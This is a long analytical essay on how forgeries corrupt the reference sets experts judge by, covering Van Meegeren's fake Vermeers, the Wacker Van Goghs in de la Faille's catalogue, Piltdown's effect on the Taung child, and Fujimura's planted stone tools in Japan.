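How small the set was in Van Meegeren's case depends on what the experts thought they were looking at. He sold six biblical fakes, which would raise the limit only to about 1.16 if compared with Vermeer's whole output. But an expert who was thinking of Vermeer's early religious pictures had little except *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary* to go by, and with one genuine work, six fakes raise the limit to 2.59. On these numbers, having so few genuine works for comparison changes the case a good deal, at least for a judge who works from an average. Goodman mentions in a footnote that the fakes supposedly came from a period from which no Vermeers were known, but he says this made them harder to detect without essentially changing the case.

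The assumptions favour the forger. A real forger can only guess at the limit, and one who cautiously goes halfway to it each time moves it half as far, to about 2.01 instead of 3.02. Another assumption is that all ten fakes err in the same direction, which is plausible if one person painted them, but the errors of several forgers with different habits would partly cancel out. The assumptions also treat style as having only one dimension, when it has more.

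Suppose the fakes are exposed, and the judge now sorts pictures into two classes, genuine and fake, by which class has the nearer average. In the case with one genuine work, the ten fakes average 2.22, so the border is at 1.11. The judge now recognises nine of the ten fakes, but the first, at 1, still passes for genuine. So does a feeble picture at −4, which is far from the genuine work but even farther from the fakes. Goodman warned the confident layperson about this second mistake.

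### Damage beyond the forged picture

Goodman's point about precedents concerns who painted a picture. In *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (2007), the philosopher Sherri Irvin argues that an undetected forgery also distorts how people understand works of undisputed authorship. She contrasts this with the views of the philosophers Alfred Lessing, Mark Sagoff and Denis Dutton, who look for the harm in the forged work itself.

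Lessing wrote in 1965 that a forgery can be just as good to look at as an original, but that it lacks artistic integrity because it is made in one century in the style of another, and so adds nothing new to the history of art. Irvin replies that some forgeries are made in the same period as the style they copy. If Georges Braque had passed off his own Cubist paintings as the work of his associate Picasso, the style would have suited the date.

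Sagoff argues that a forgery and an original can't be compared at all. A word like "skilful" has meaning only relative to a class. A picture can be skilful for a Vermeer or skilful for a forgery, but he recognises no legitimate class that contains both. If he were right, nobody could learn anything about Vermeer's art by comparing it with Van Meegeren's forgeries. Irvin answers that people do so all the time. They notice the limp hands and inconsistent light in the fakes and understand the originals better as a result, much as scientists learn from a control group.

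Dutton thinks that a forgery misrepresents an achievement. He imagines a listener who is thrilled by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* until a friend mentions that the engineers sped it up. The sound is the same, but the listener had been admiring speed that he thought was the pianist's. In the same way, people who admired *Emmaus* were mistaken about what its painter had done. Dutton says that imitating a seventeenth-century style in the twentieth century was "far from negligible", but it wasn't Vermeer's achievement. Irvin agrees with much of this, but she objects that all three accounts suggest that a museum solves the problem when it takes the picture down.

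Irvin's own account starts from how people learn to judge art. They have no axioms or clear tests, so they have to rely on trust. Someone who loves the light in Cézanne's landscapes may be puzzled that he treats foliage and buildings so differently. Because Cézanne has earned some trust, the viewer assumes there may be a reason, keeps looking, and may eventually see one. If not, the viewer can withdraw the trust. She thinks this is a sensible way to learn, and that art historians have no better one when they meet something new.

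A forger can combine what people already admire with features that have nothing to do with it. The faces in Van Meegeren's *Emmaus* have deep-set, hollow eyes, which remind Irvin of photographs of 1930s celebrities. As long as viewers accepted the picture as a Vermeer, they took the eyes to be Vermeer's too, and had a reason to admire similar eyes in other pictures. Van Meegeren also imitated Frans Hals and Pieter de Hooch. Irvin infers that these painters would have seemed to share traits with Vermeer that actually came from Van Meegeren. A historian tracing influences could then go wrong even about artists Van Meegeren had never imitated.

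Most of this describes what *would* have happened, and Irvin names no scholar who misread a Hals because of Van Meegeren. But Keazor describes something close to an actual case. Before 1937, scholars could regard *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary* as an exception in Vermeer's work or as the survivor of a lost group. They also wondered whether another unusual picture, *Diana and Her Companions*, reflected a journey to Italy. *Emmaus* seemed to answer both questions. Bredius dated it to around the same time as *Martha and Mary* or perhaps a little later. Anyone who accepted this had to reinterpret the genuine picture as part of a religious period that never existed.

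Irvin concludes that exposing a forgery and removing it isn't enough. The judge in the worked example could return to a limit of 1 immediately by deleting the ten fakes and recalculating the average. People can't do this, because they don't keep a record of which beliefs came from which picture, and they may never have put some of those beliefs into words. Irvin expects the repair to take years. She wants scholars to keep studying the exposed fakes, which may even leave them with a better understanding than if there had been no forgeries. De Vries's book on Vermeer gives her some support. According to Essential Vermeer, he completely revised the text as well as the catalogue for the 1948 edition, though many of the errors he corrected were older than *Emmaus*.

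Irvin thinks some forgeries do more harm than others. One that hangs in a collector's house misleads only the few people who see it. A very skilful one is likely to go undetected longest, but it may do less damage in that time because it contains less of the forger's own style. In the worked example, a fake painted exactly at 0 would not change the average of a clean set. Irvin adds that viewers may become more perceptive over time, which the example leaves out. They may then notice foreign traits in a picture they still believe is genuine, and credit those traits to the master.

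### Fitting the record or explaining it

In an endnote, Dutton wrote that he believed Goodman was right about Van Meegeren, but warned that nobody had adequately chronicled how the critics reached their verdicts. In his reconstruction, *Emmaus* was a plausible Vermeer, if perhaps not a fine one, with some of Van Meegeren's own mannerisms, most obviously in the faces. The later pictures had more of these mannerisms, but the change was gradual enough that the earlier pictures "tended to validate" each new one. That fits the weight-lifting experiment by Sherif and colleagues, in which only a nearby example drew the ratings towards it.

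Keazor, like Schjeldahl, thinks the later fakes only had to resemble *Emmaus*, but he goes further. He writes that people compared them with *Emmaus* and its "siblings" instead of with real Vermeers, and that the fakes then began to develop a style of their own. These people would be like the judge who goes by the closest accepted work, and whose limit reached 11. But Keazor cites no report in which an expert makes this comparison. He notes that Van Meegeren reused props, including the white jug from *Emmaus*, which would have strengthened the resemblance, but he attributes the reuse to convenience.

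At least one of the later fakes also invited comparison with a genuine Vermeer. Van Meegeren borrowed from the *Girl with a Pearl Earring* for the head of Saint John in the *Last Supper*, according to a passage quoted by Essential Vermeer. When investigators later X-rayed the two pictures, they found a strong contrast between light and shadow in the girl's face but little in the saint's, according to the RKD. Van Meegeren had copied what a buyer could see, so he evidently still cared whether his pictures looked like real Vermeers, even after several sales.

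Van Meegeren could sell forgeries without false precedents, which weakens the case that such precedents got his later pictures accepted. Collectors bought both of his De Hooch interiors, although he had no earlier accepted De Hooch to support them and De Hooch's real interiors were available for comparison. Essential Vermeer also lists *Man and Woman at a Spinet*, a fake of 1932 that went to the Amsterdam banker Fritz Mannheimer. *Emmaus* had no biblical fake before it. His false Vermeers may have helped him to sell *worse* forgeries, but showing that would require someone to measure the forgeries' quality without knowing the order in which he painted them.

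The pictures also had a technique in common. In 1945 Time's *Art* column reported that experts had laughed at Van Meegeren's confession, and had good reason to, because they had authenticated the paintings with chemical, X-ray and infra-red tests. If those tests couldn't detect his method in *Emmaus*, they were unlikely to detect it in the *Last Supper*, whatever anyone believed about Vermeer's style. Keazor himself says that Van Meegeren's technique helped the careless later pictures to pass.

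The eight sales also aren't eight separate tests of Goodman's argument. CODART, a network of curators of Dutch and Flemish art, names Van Beuningen and Van der Vorm among the important collectors who bought several of the pictures. Someone who has already spent a fortune on one such picture has a motive to believe the next one is genuine, even if his idea of what a Vermeer looks like hasn't changed.

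The best evidence that one fake helped another is that Van Beuningen bought the *Last Supper* when he already owned its alleged study, the *Head of Christ*. This is reference contamination with a visible effect. But the effect came from the supposed link between these two pictures, and it needn't have changed what he required of a Vermeer in general.

Goodman's claim that further mistakes became inevitable is therefore too strong. The record is consistent with a weaker version but doesn't establish it. His claim about today's laypeople is also untested, since they usually know in advance which pictures are fake. Fowles rejected *Emmaus* in 1937 without the help of any labelled Van Meegerens. A fair test would train people on a few labelled examples of each painter's work and then show them unfamiliar pictures without labels.

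For the 1940s, the most useful evidence would be an expert's written opinion on one of the later fakes, naming the works it was compared with. If those were *Emmaus* and the *Head of Christ*, both earlier fakes, Goodman would be right about that sale. An expert who accepted the picture after comparing it with the *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, a real Vermeer, would have applied the old standard badly.

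## The Wacker Van Goghs: false pictures in the standard catalogue

Experts did give written verdicts on each picture in another group of forgeries. In the 1920s the Berlin dealer Otto Wacker sold some thirty paintings as the work of Vincent van Gogh (1853–1890). Leading specialists certified them. One of these specialists included them in the standard catalogue, then rejected them all, and later declared some genuine again.

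### A reference set in print

A catalogue raisonné lists every work by an artist that the scholar compiling it accepts as genuine. An entry usually gives the title, date, size, provenance and owner, with a photograph and a number. Jacob-Baart de la Faille, a Dutch lawyer and critic, published the first one for Van Gogh in 1928, in four volumes, and scholars still identify the paintings by his F numbers. Hardly anyone can see all of an artist's scattered works, so most people who need a set of genuine works for comparison use the catalogue.

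In 1964 the New York owners of a Wacker picture of olive trees offered it to Sotheby's. Sotheby's consulted the editors revising de la Faille's catalogue and turned the picture down after they rejected it, according to Koldehoff's *The Wacker forgeries* (2002). A court also relied on the catalogue. In 1948 the Zurich industrialist Emil Bührle bought a supposed Van Gogh self-portrait that was a copy by an amateur, Judith Gérard. When he tried to undo the purchase, the court replied that de la Faille's 1939 edition had reported Gérard's story and that a collector like him should have known it.

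### How the pictures got in

Wacker had been a professional dancer. Around the end of 1925 he began to offer Van Goghs to Berlin dealers, one after another. He said they belonged to a Russian aristocrat who had smuggled them into Switzerland, and that relatives in the Soviet Union would suffer if he gave the name. The story suited the market. Feilchenfeldt's *Van Gogh fakes* (1989) explains that Germans already owned 120 works by Van Gogh in 1914, and that by the 1920s they wanted more than the trade could supply. Feilchenfeldt is the son of one of the two dealers who exposed Wacker, so his account isn't neutral, but it is closely documented.

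De la Faille and two other critics vouched for the pictures. Julius Meier-Graefe, the German critic whose popular books had made Van Gogh a legend, certified 25 of the pictures, and Hans Rosenhagen wrote favourable reports on 14. Their certificates and reports let Wacker sell to respected galleries. The dealer Hugo Perls alone owned 11 of the fakes.

De la Faille's 1928 catalogue contained 33 suspect pictures, all of which he traced to Wacker or to a "Swiss private collection". Koldehoff doubts that three of them ever passed through Wacker's hands, partly because one was already in a German collection in 1918. He thinks Wacker's brother Leonhard, a painter and restorer, probably made the other thirty.

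For each of those thirty, Koldehoff identifies at least one genuine work that the forger copied in whole or in part. One still life shows a plate of bread rolls because the forger misread the potatoes in the original. Wacker once took a genuine painting of olive trees on commission from the Matthiesen gallery. Soon afterwards he had two new versions to sell, according to the gallery's owner, or three, according to Koldehoff. Van Gogh often repeated a subject, so another version didn't look suspicious. An article on the website Vincent van Gogh Gallery points out that a forger could also fake a lost painting that Van Gogh had described in his published letters.

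The experts who judged Van Meegeren's false Vermeers had almost nothing to compare them with, but Van Gogh left more than 2,100 paintings and drawings. In the earlier worked example, where a judge accepts anything within 1 of the average, adding 33 fakes to 2,100 genuine works would raise the limit only from 1 to about 1.016. Wacker also did not need a lower standard, because a copy of a real Van Gogh already resembles Van Gogh's work. His fakes contaminated the reference set without much changing anyone's idea of the artist's style. The danger was that people who trusted the catalogue would accept the pictures without judging them.

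### Four pictures on the floor

In January 1928 the Berlin gallery of Paul Cassirer was preparing a Van Gogh exhibition to mark the new catalogue. The staff had hung everything except four paintings that Wacker was lending, and had left gaps for them. When the four arrived, someone stood them on the floor beneath the gaps. Grete Ring, who ran the gallery with the elder Walter Feilchenfeldt, stopped when she saw them. She called Feilchenfeldt over, and they agreed that all four were fakes.

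Ring later wrote that the Wacker pictures looked like cotton patches on a brocade robe. *Von Fälschern und aufmerksamen Blicken*, a museum catalogue entry by Gurjanov, quotes the passage, in which Ring remembers three pictures, not four. The two dealers then went through de la Faille's catalogue and found the rest of the 33. De la Faille had made the pictures look respectable by printing them with their provenance, but this also made it easy to see that they all came from the same place.

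Ring and Feilchenfeldt testified that they had come across all these pictures separately in earlier years and had dismissed each as either weak or false. Those judgments, made of each picture on its own, had no effect. In the exhibition room, the dealers could compare the pictures with the genuine works around them. This was hardly a controlled test, since they knew who had sent the four pictures and may already have had doubts about them. But it didn't require a theory about Van Gogh's development or a memory of his other paintings.

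Ludwig Justi, the director of Berlin's Nationalgalerie, repeated the comparison on a larger scale the following winter. He exhibited the Van Goghs of the Dutch collector Helene Kröller-Müller and placed Wacker pictures nearby. Feilchenfeldt says there were ten, but Justi wrote at the time that two were on public view and that he was showing eight more only to experts, because he lacked permission to exhibit them. The Nationalgalerie quotes him in its record of a seized forgery, *Schnitter im Kornfeld (in der Manier von Vincent van Gogh)*. Justi concluded that every Wacker picture was a forgery "beyond any doubt".

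Kröller-Müller, the collector who had lent him the genuine pictures, was not convinced. In December 1928, eleven months after the scene at Cassirer's, she bought a Wacker seascape on the recommendation of her adviser, H. P. Bremmer. *A Dutch museum has just put its fake Van Gogh on show* (Bailey, 2026) reports that, in the view of her museum's curator, the painting's colours and short brushstrokes don't match what Van Gogh painted on his visit to the Mediterranean in June 1888, and look slightly more like his work of a year later. Even with a large reference set, then, a judge has to pick the right part of it for comparison and be willing to look.

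### De la Faille changes his mind

De la Faille asked the painter's nephew, Vincent Willem van Gogh, whether the family had ever sold some thirty paintings that were supposedly in Switzerland. The nephew answered on 16 March 1928 that he could find no trace of such a sale. Cassirer was the only buyer who had ever taken more than thirty pictures from his mother. De la Faille withdrew all the Wacker pictures and in 1930 published a separate catalogue of 174 false Van Goghs that included them. He wrote of Kröller-Müller's seascape, "It is a very beautiful work, but not by Van Gogh."

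At Wacker's trial in April 1932, De la Faille said that he had been wrong again and that five of the pictures were genuine. In the 1939 edition of his catalogue he accepted seven. Bremmer, who also testified, discussed sixteen pictures and called eight genuine and eight fake. The table shows the eight that Bremmer accepted. De la Faille had listed all of them as genuine in 1928 and as false in 1930.

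| Picture | De la Faille, 1932 | Bremmer, 1932 | De la Faille, 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-portrait (F385) | Fake | Genuine | Genuine |
| Boats at Saintes-Maries (F418) | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Self-portrait with easel (F523) | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Cypresses (F614) | Fake | Genuine | Genuine |
| Wheatfield with rising moon (F625bis) | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Road with two poplars (F639) | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
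| Wheatfield with rising moon (F736) | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Wheatfield with a tree (F824) | Fake | Genuine | Not listed |

This is a clear case of evaluator drift, because the paintings stayed the same throughout. The first reversal is easy to defend, since the nephew's letter was new evidence, but the second is harder to justify. De la Faille's main argument was that one of the wheatfields exactly matched a description in Van Gogh's letters, which the forger could have read too. He also never explained how any of the restored pictures had got from the artist to Wacker. The provenance of all the Wacker pictures depended on the same anonymous Russian, so anyone who accepted five had to explain why the story was true for those and false for the rest.

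De la Faille's final list consists of seven of the eight pictures that Bremmer accepted. If he had picked seven at random from the sixteen that Bremmer discussed, the chance that Bremmer had accepted them all would have been about 1 in 1,430. Perhaps both men simply preferred the better forgeries. But de la Faille also cited Bremmer's agreement in support of his own view, and a reader of the 1939 catalogue couldn't tell whether the two men had reached their conclusions separately.

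### The evidence in court

The trial opened in Berlin on 6 April 1932. The nephew testified that the family's sales records showed no Russian buyer, which Feilchenfeldt considers the most important evidence. The experts who followed him split largely along national lines. Justi and most of the other Germans rejected every picture, while the Dutch specialists defended some. Rosenhagen, a German, thought the paintings inferior but genuine. Bremmer said that only inner perception could separate true from false. Meier-Graefe now believed all the pictures were fakes, but said that some were so good that, if anyone proved them false, nobody could ever tell a real Van Gogh from a forgery. Kienlechner (2023), in *Wenn es um van Gogh Fälschungen geht*, quotes this remark sympathetically and argues the court never gave the story of a Russian owner a fair hearing.

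The physical evidence came from several people:

- The Dutch restorer A. M. de Wild found resin in the paint that Van Gogh had not used. It would have made the paint dry faster, according to Phaidon's *Foiling the Forgers with Noah Charney*.
- Hellmuth Ruhemann, a Berlin museum conservator, judged 11 of the 16 pictures he examined to be certain forgeries. He pointed to dirt and dents that someone had added on purpose.
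- Theodor Stoperan, a former manager at Cassirer's, had already written in 1929 that Van Gogh used a typical French canvas from his Paris years onwards, and that the forger had not. Stoperan also noticed fine cracks in the paint. Van Gogh painted in a single layer, and his pictures don't crack in that way.
- The restorer Kurt Wehlte took X-rays. In the pictures he used as genuine examples, the brushstrokes varied in strength according to their purpose. In the Wacker pictures they were uniform, and he called the handling stuttering and anxious.

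Wehlte's test had a flaw that nobody noticed at the time. One of his genuine examples was a *Wheatfield with Reaper* that Justi had bought in Paris in 1929. The editors of the 1970 catalogue classified it as a forgery too. Feilchenfeldt remarks that if they were right, the X-rays proved only that different forgers had painted the two canvases. The other laboratory findings also depended on comparison with accepted Van Goghs, but a mistake about one picture would matter less where the examiner had looked at many.

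The evidence police seized from Leonhard Wacker's studio didn't depend on any reference set. It included another wheatfield with a reaper and a preparatory study for it, signed and dated "LW 27". Ludwig Thormaehlen, a curator at the Nationalgalerie, reported in July 1929 that the painter of the study had worked from a reproduction and guessed the colours, which were nothing like Van Gogh's. He thought a second study was a colour trial for the self-portrait with easel, F523. De la Faille nevertheless declared that self-portrait genuine in 1932 and again in 1939.

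The court convicted Otto Wacker of fraud and falsifying documents on 19 April 1932 and sentenced him to a year in prison. On appeal that December, almost five years after the pictures stood on Cassirer's floor, he got 19 months and a fine of 30,000 Reichsmarks. Unlike Van Meegeren, he never confessed.

### How independent were the certificates?

For a buyer who had certificates from de la Faille and Meier-Graefe, the F number added no further assurance, because de la Faille had assigned it himself. The two certificates may not have been independent, because both experts repeatedly said how much they trusted Wacker, the dealer. Suppose that each expert wrongly accepts one good fake in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same fake only one time in 25. If both rely on the dealer's word, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could be as high as one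 in five.

Both experts also had ties to the seller. De la Faille wrote the preface to the catalogue of Wacker's own exhibition of Van Gogh drawings in December 1927. Wacker published Meier-Graefe's book on the drawings, which had the false F523 as its frontispiece. Koldehoff (2002) adds in *When myth seems stronger than scholarship* that de la Faille sometimes dealt in art, charged for his opinions, had a financial interest in an auction house and had helped to sell the Wacker pictures. When Meier-Graefe was asked in court what certificates were worth, he answered "Terribly little!" and said that people who relied on them when buying deserved to be deceived.

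The reversals alone don't prove that anyone was corrupt. In *De strijd om de echte Vincent van Gogh*, a dissertation on Van Gogh experts, Tromp (2006) gives two kinds of reason for contradictory verdicts. Experts may use different methods or know different facts, but they may also be protecting their money, authority or honour. De la Faille's case probably involved both kinds. His retraction in 1928–30 went against his own interests, which counts in his favour. The reinstatements pleased important owners, including Kröller-Müller and the American banker Chester Dale, who had bought F523. Both still believed in their pictures after the conviction.

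### After the verdict

After de la Faille put pictures back in the catalogue, others could rely on it again. In 1953 a London woman offered the Tate the small self-portrait F385 for £19,500. The director declined because the gallery couldn't afford it. De la Faille's 1939 listing "would certainly have encouraged" the Tate to think the picture was genuine, according to The Art Newspaper's *Tate considered acquiring a Van Gogh self-portrait later exposed as fake* (2024). The Kröller-Müller Museum kept its seascape on display until 1947.

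Dale left F523 to the National Gallery of Art in Washington, which still catalogued it as a Van Gogh in 1975, five years after the editors of the revised de la Faille had rejected it. The gallery now attributes it to an anonymous artist.

The revised edition of 1970 corrected most of de la Faille's reinstatements but wrongly included F812 as genuine. This was a Wacker view of the plain at Auvers that de la Faille had rejected in 1930 and never restored. Jan Hulsker also accepted it in his 1996 catalogue. Both publications gave its location as the Phillips Collection in Washington, which told Koldehoff's informants in 1998 that it had no record of ever owning the picture.

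Experts have also mistaken real Van Goghs for fakes. Kienlechner cites a 2020 article by Bailey on nine such paintings, including a self-portrait in Oslo.

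## Piltdown and the Japanese stone-tool hoax: planted finds that later finds had to match

Wacker's forger copied existing paintings, but someone who plants a fossil or a stone tool can supply the first known example of something scientists expect to find. If scientists accept it, later genuine discoveries may have to match it to be accepted.

### A skull that met expectations

In December 1912 Arthur Smith Woodward, Keeper of Geology at what is now London's Natural History Museum, and Charles Dawson, a country solicitor who collected fossils, announced a new human ancestor. They had parts of a thick, human-like braincase and an ape-like lower jaw with two worn molars. Dawson said he had found them in a gravel bed near the village of Piltdown in Sussex. Crude stone tools and fragments of fossil mammals, all stained the same reddish brown as the gravel, suggested the bones were extremely old.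 The two men named the creature *Eoanthropus dawsoni*, "Dawson's dawn man".

British scientists already expected the missing link between apes and humans to have a large brain, an ape-like face and jaws, and heavily fossilised bone, according to De Groote, Girdland Flink and colleagues (2016), in *New genetic and morphological evidence suggests a single hoaxer created 'Piltdown man'*. Dawson knew many of these scientists and would have known what they were hoping for. There was also some rivalry with Germany, where an important early jaw had been found in 1907. In his first letter to Smith Woodward about Piltdown, Dawson promised that his piece of skull would rival the German species in solidity.

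Some anatomists were unconvinced. David Waterston in 1913, Gerrit Miller in 1915, and others thought the jaw came from an ape and the skull from a human, and the two had ended up in the same gravel by accident. The doubters could point out that the mammal fossils belonged to two different periods and that some of the tools were much more sophisticated than others. They were right that the bones didn't belong together, but they didn't suspect fraud.

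### How new finds answered the critics

Smith Woodward's reconstruction of the skull needed a canine tooth, so he made a model of one. On 11 August 1913 the anatomist Arthur Keith ridiculed the reconstruction at a medical congress in London. On 30 August a real canine turned up at Piltdown, remarkably similar to the model. De Groote and colleagues say that the find silenced many of the critics.

In 1915 Dawson reported more remains of *Eoanthropus* from a second site, about three kilometres away. The tooth and skull fragments matched the first set and won over some of the remaining doubters, because the same accident was very unlikely to happen at two independent sites.

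The finds from the two Piltdown sites were not independent. De Groote and colleagues recovered DNA from the canine found at the first site and the molar found at the second. The sequences matched, and they came from an orang-utan whose closest relatives now live in south-west Sarawak, on Borneo. The molar's shape also linked it to the jaw from the first site, so all the ape material very probably came from one animal. Dawson never revealed exactly where the second site was, and nobody found further significant fossils at either site after he died in 1916.

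The forged wear on the second site's molar is much better than on the first two molars. De Groote and colleagues suggest that the forger, most likely Dawson, may have learned from the discussions of the earlier finds, though they leave open how much he had planned from the start. If he did, he learned what to make next from the critics' objections.

### How the fraud came apart

During the 1920s and 1930s, other scientists discovered early human fossils in China, Indonesia and Africa. None combined a human braincase with an ape's jaw, and Piltdown became, in the words of *The Elimination of Piltdown Man*, "the odd man out". To keep Piltdown in the record, some scientists supposed that two kinds of early human had developed side by side. This let them accept the new fossils too, but they no longer knew which line had led to modern humans.

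Most scholars couldn't inspect the Piltdown bones closely, because the museum locked away the originals and offered casts, which reproduce a bone's shape but not its chemistry. In 1948 Kenneth Oakley, who worked at the museum, described a chemical test of age. Buried bone absorbs fluorine from groundwater over time. The rate varies from place to place, so the test is most useful for comparing bones from the same deposit. If the Piltdown skull and jaw had lain together in the gravel since the creature's death, they should have contained similar amounts of fluorine. Oakley concluded that the remains were probably not all the same age, and that the jaw was much younger than Dawson and Smith Woodward had claimed. Like the later lead test on *Emmaus*, the fluorine test didn't rely on likeness to specimens that experts had already accepted.

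The jaw's recent age didn't prove fraud, but the Oxford anthropologist Joseph Weiner reasoned that if someone had treated the jaw to make it look old, they might have treated the teeth as well. Weiner, Oakley and the anatomist Wilfrid Le Gros Clark examined the originals and reported in 1953 that someone had altered and stained the jaw and canine of a recent ape and planted them with pieces of a recent human skull. The mammal fossils were genuine but came from many other places. Someone had used a steel knife to carve the supposed bone tool known as the "cricket bat" for its shape.

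The forgery was not especially skilful. Modern scans suggest that the forger pulled out the molars, filed them down and put them back with putty, leaving one badly seated in its socket. De Groote and colleagues think that scientists might have discovered the forgery earlier if more of them had been able to see the originals. A dental surgeon, Alvan Marston, had long maintained that the jaw was an ape's and that the canine came from an orang-utan's upper jaw. He was right about the animal, but the canine was a lower tooth.

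### The Taung child

In late 1924 Raymond Dart, a professor of anatomy in Johannesburg, received the fossil skull of a child from a quarry at Taung in South Africa. He described it in *Nature* the following February as an extinct ape intermediate between living apes and humans, and named it *Australopithecus africanus*. It had a small brain, but its teeth and jaws were fairly human. Piltdown had a large brain and an ape's jaw, so anyone who took it as the model of an early human would expect the opposite combination.

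A contaminated reference set can therefore lead an evaluator to accept a false item because it resembles the fakes, as in the precedent-class argument. It can also lead the evaluator to reject a true item because it doesn't resemble them, as the judge did in the earlier worked example.

People often blame Piltdown for Taung's slow acceptance. *Dart and the Taung juvenile* (Rowan and Wood, 2024) gives this idea some support, naming Piltdown as one of two obstacles that Dart faced. The other was the belief that humans had originated in south-east Asia. The German biologist Ernst Haeckel had argued that the Asian apes were our closest relatives, and in the 1890s Eugène Dubois had found a small-brained fossil human on Java. So even without Piltdown, many scientists would have been looking for the earliest humans in Asia rather than Africa.

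The objections that Keith, Smith Woodward and two other leading scientists published in *Nature* were different. According to Rowan and Wood, they focused on the fossil being a juvenile and on its poorly known geological setting. One commentator said that its human-like features were essentially those of an infant gorilla or chimpanzee. This was a reasonable worry, because young apes look more human than adults do, and Dart had almost only adult skulls of living apes for comparison.

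*The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers of southern African hominin diversity* also attributes the delay to the child's age, and says it lasted until adult fossils were found elsewhere in South Africa. The palaeontologist Robert Broom obtained the first of these from the Sterkfontein caves in 1936, and digging there resumed in 1947 after a wartime break. If the adult fossils changed people's minds, acceptance didn't require the exposure of Piltdown in 1953, which is a good reason to doubt that Piltdown was the main obstacle.

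The critics may have had reasons they did not publish. Smith Woodward had introduced Piltdown to the world, and Keith had called it "the earliest specimen of humanity yet discovered", so a fossil that contradicted it would have been especially unwelcome to both men. The commentators also seem to have applied a double standard. They wanted better geological evidence from Taung, but Piltdown had entered the textbooks of human evolution even though its gravel bed contained mammals of two different periods.

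But Keith could also dismiss Taung without relying on Piltdown. In a 1931 book he classed it as an extinct cousin of the gorilla and chimpanzee. Dart had argued that the region was too dry for forest apes. Keith replied that, since apes live in forests, the skull was itself evidence that jungle had once covered South Africa. He could have used this argument to dismiss any evidence about the landscape.

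Dart, too, used Piltdown for comparison. In his *Nature* paper he compared the front of its lower jaw with Taung's and remarked that Piltdown scarcely differed from an ape there. Although he accepted the forgery as a real fossil, he still judged Taung correctly.

It is hard to say how much the forgery added to the delay. Scientists already expected early humans to have large brains before Dawson announced the Piltdown find, and the forger exploited that expectation. Without Piltdown, they would probably still have distrusted the small-brained Taung child from Africa, but they would not have had a fossil that seemed to prove them right. Piltdown may well have prolonged the resistance to Taung, but the child's age and the uncertain geology explain more of it.

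### Real tools in the wrong layer

Japan's acid soils destroy most ancient bone, so archaeologists looking for the country's earliest inhabitants depend heavily on stone tools. They often date the tools by the layers of volcanic ash above and below them, as Nakazawa (2010) explains in *Dual Nature in the Creation of Disciplinary Identity*. To prove that people lived in Japan at an early date, an archaeologist has to show both that a stone is a tool and that the layer it came from is old.

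Before 1980, claims that stone tools in Japan were very old usually failed because either their age or their human origin was in doubt, as Ikawa-Smith (2016) recounts in *Introduction to "Starting Over"*. The finds from Gongenyama were undoubtedly hand-axes, but an amateur had collected them during building work, and their date rested on his memory, years later, of which layer they had lain beneath. At Sōzudai, archaeologists had excavated carefully in layers that were certainly old, but many of their colleagues thought the stones had broken naturally.

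Shinichi Fujimura's finds met both requirements. Fujimura was an amateur from Miyagi Prefecture, in northern Japan, who spent his holidays looking for ancient sites. He took genuine Jōmon-period stone tools from his own collection and buried them under much older volcanic ash. Anyone could see that they were tools, and the ash gave them a false date. In April 1980, at a site called Zazaragi, professional archaeologists and earth scientists watched him recover ten tools from a layer clearly older than 30,000 years.

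More sites followed, and the dates went further back. Colleagues nicknamed Fujimura "God's Hands" for his luck (Romey 2001, *"God's Hands" Did the Devil's Work*), and excavators elsewhere in Japan invited him to advise them on where to dig. The oldest tools came from a layer almost 600,000 years old at Kamitakamori, also in Miyagi. *For the people, by the people* (Hudson 2005) reports that Japan's archaeologists and public came to widely accept that people had lived there for more than half a million years. Abroad, *Toward Peopling the New World* (Reynolds 1986), an article in an American journal, discussed the claims as possible evidence about when people first reached the Americas.

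Each accepted find made the next more credible in two ways. It added to the evidence that people had lived in Japan so early, which made another early site less surprising. It also improved Fujimura's reputation, which gave colleagues more reason to trust his next find. These effects are hard to separate because Fujimura was involved in so many of the discoveries.

The "post-holes" are better evidence that archaeologists' expectations had changed, because here the excavators misread genuine evidence instead of accepting a fake. In autumn 2000 Fujimura's team announced that it had found post-holes at Kamitakamori, apparently the remains of dwellings. Investigators later concluded that all the post-holes and pits reported from the sites they re-examined were natural discolorations of the soil. The excavators had mistaken them for the remains of buildings, probably because the planted tools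 had convinced them that people had lived there.

### Earlier objections

Archaeologists had criticised the Miyagi finds in public long before the exposure. In October 1985 Toshiaki Kamata, one of the archaeologists behind the finds and later the director of Fujimura's institute, replied in an article whose title means "On recent criticism of the Early and Middle Palaeolithic in Miyagi Prefecture" (Kamata 1985). The next year Oda and Keally (1986) rejected the claims altogether in *A Critical Look at the Palaeolithic and "Lower Palaeolithic" Research in Miyagi Prefecture*. They had interviewed Kamata and his colleague Michio Okamura, read the publications and studied the stones. They concluded that Miyagi had no proven human artefacts older than 30,000 years and that the claims were based on "flawed research". Like the Piltdown doubters, they saw that the evidence was bad but did not allege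 fraud, at least in their summary.

The finds continued for another fourteen years. Nakazawa blames the way Japanese archaeology was organised. Newspapers reported discoveries as soon as excavators announced them, and local governments welcomed the publicity. Academic archaeologists, who should have checked the finds and published full analyses, mostly circulated brief results within closed networks. Hudson adds that postwar archaeologists saw their subject as the people's history, so they were sympathetic to an amateur who made great discoveries.

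### The photographs and the audit

Some archaeologists were uneasy about Fujimura's success, and the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* formed a team to follow him. On 5 November 2000 it published pictures of him burying tools at Kamitakamori. At first he admitted to faking finds only there and at one other site, in Hokkaido. By October 2001 the number of sites had risen to 42, according to The Japan Times' *archaeologist faked finds at 42 sites* (2001).

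A Japanese Archaeological Association committee examined about 3,000 artefacts from around 200 sites where Fujimura had worked or might have worked. Ikawa-Smith reports that it threw out more than 100 collections of tools. The project summary *Investigation on Evaluation Methods for the Significance of the Early and Middle Paleolithic Sites*, in the Japanese grants database KAKEN, covers research by Meiji University and its partners between 2001 and 2004 and puts the number of forged sites at 168. Hudson puts it at more than 180. On either count, Fujimura, like Van Meegeren, had confessed to only part of what investigators attributed to him.

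The investigators looked for signs that a tool had come from somewhere else. Many had fresh scars, rubbed edges or streaks of iron oxide, which a plough or spade can leave when it strikes a stone. Some had black soil on them. Japan's dark topsoil formed after the Ice Age, so a tool that had lain in much older sediment shouldn't have carried any. The investigators also re-excavated several sites, including Zazaragi, which the government had made a National Historic Site. They found that Fujimura's methods had been simple, and that earlier excavators could have detected the planting at any time by carefully examining the soil under a tool.

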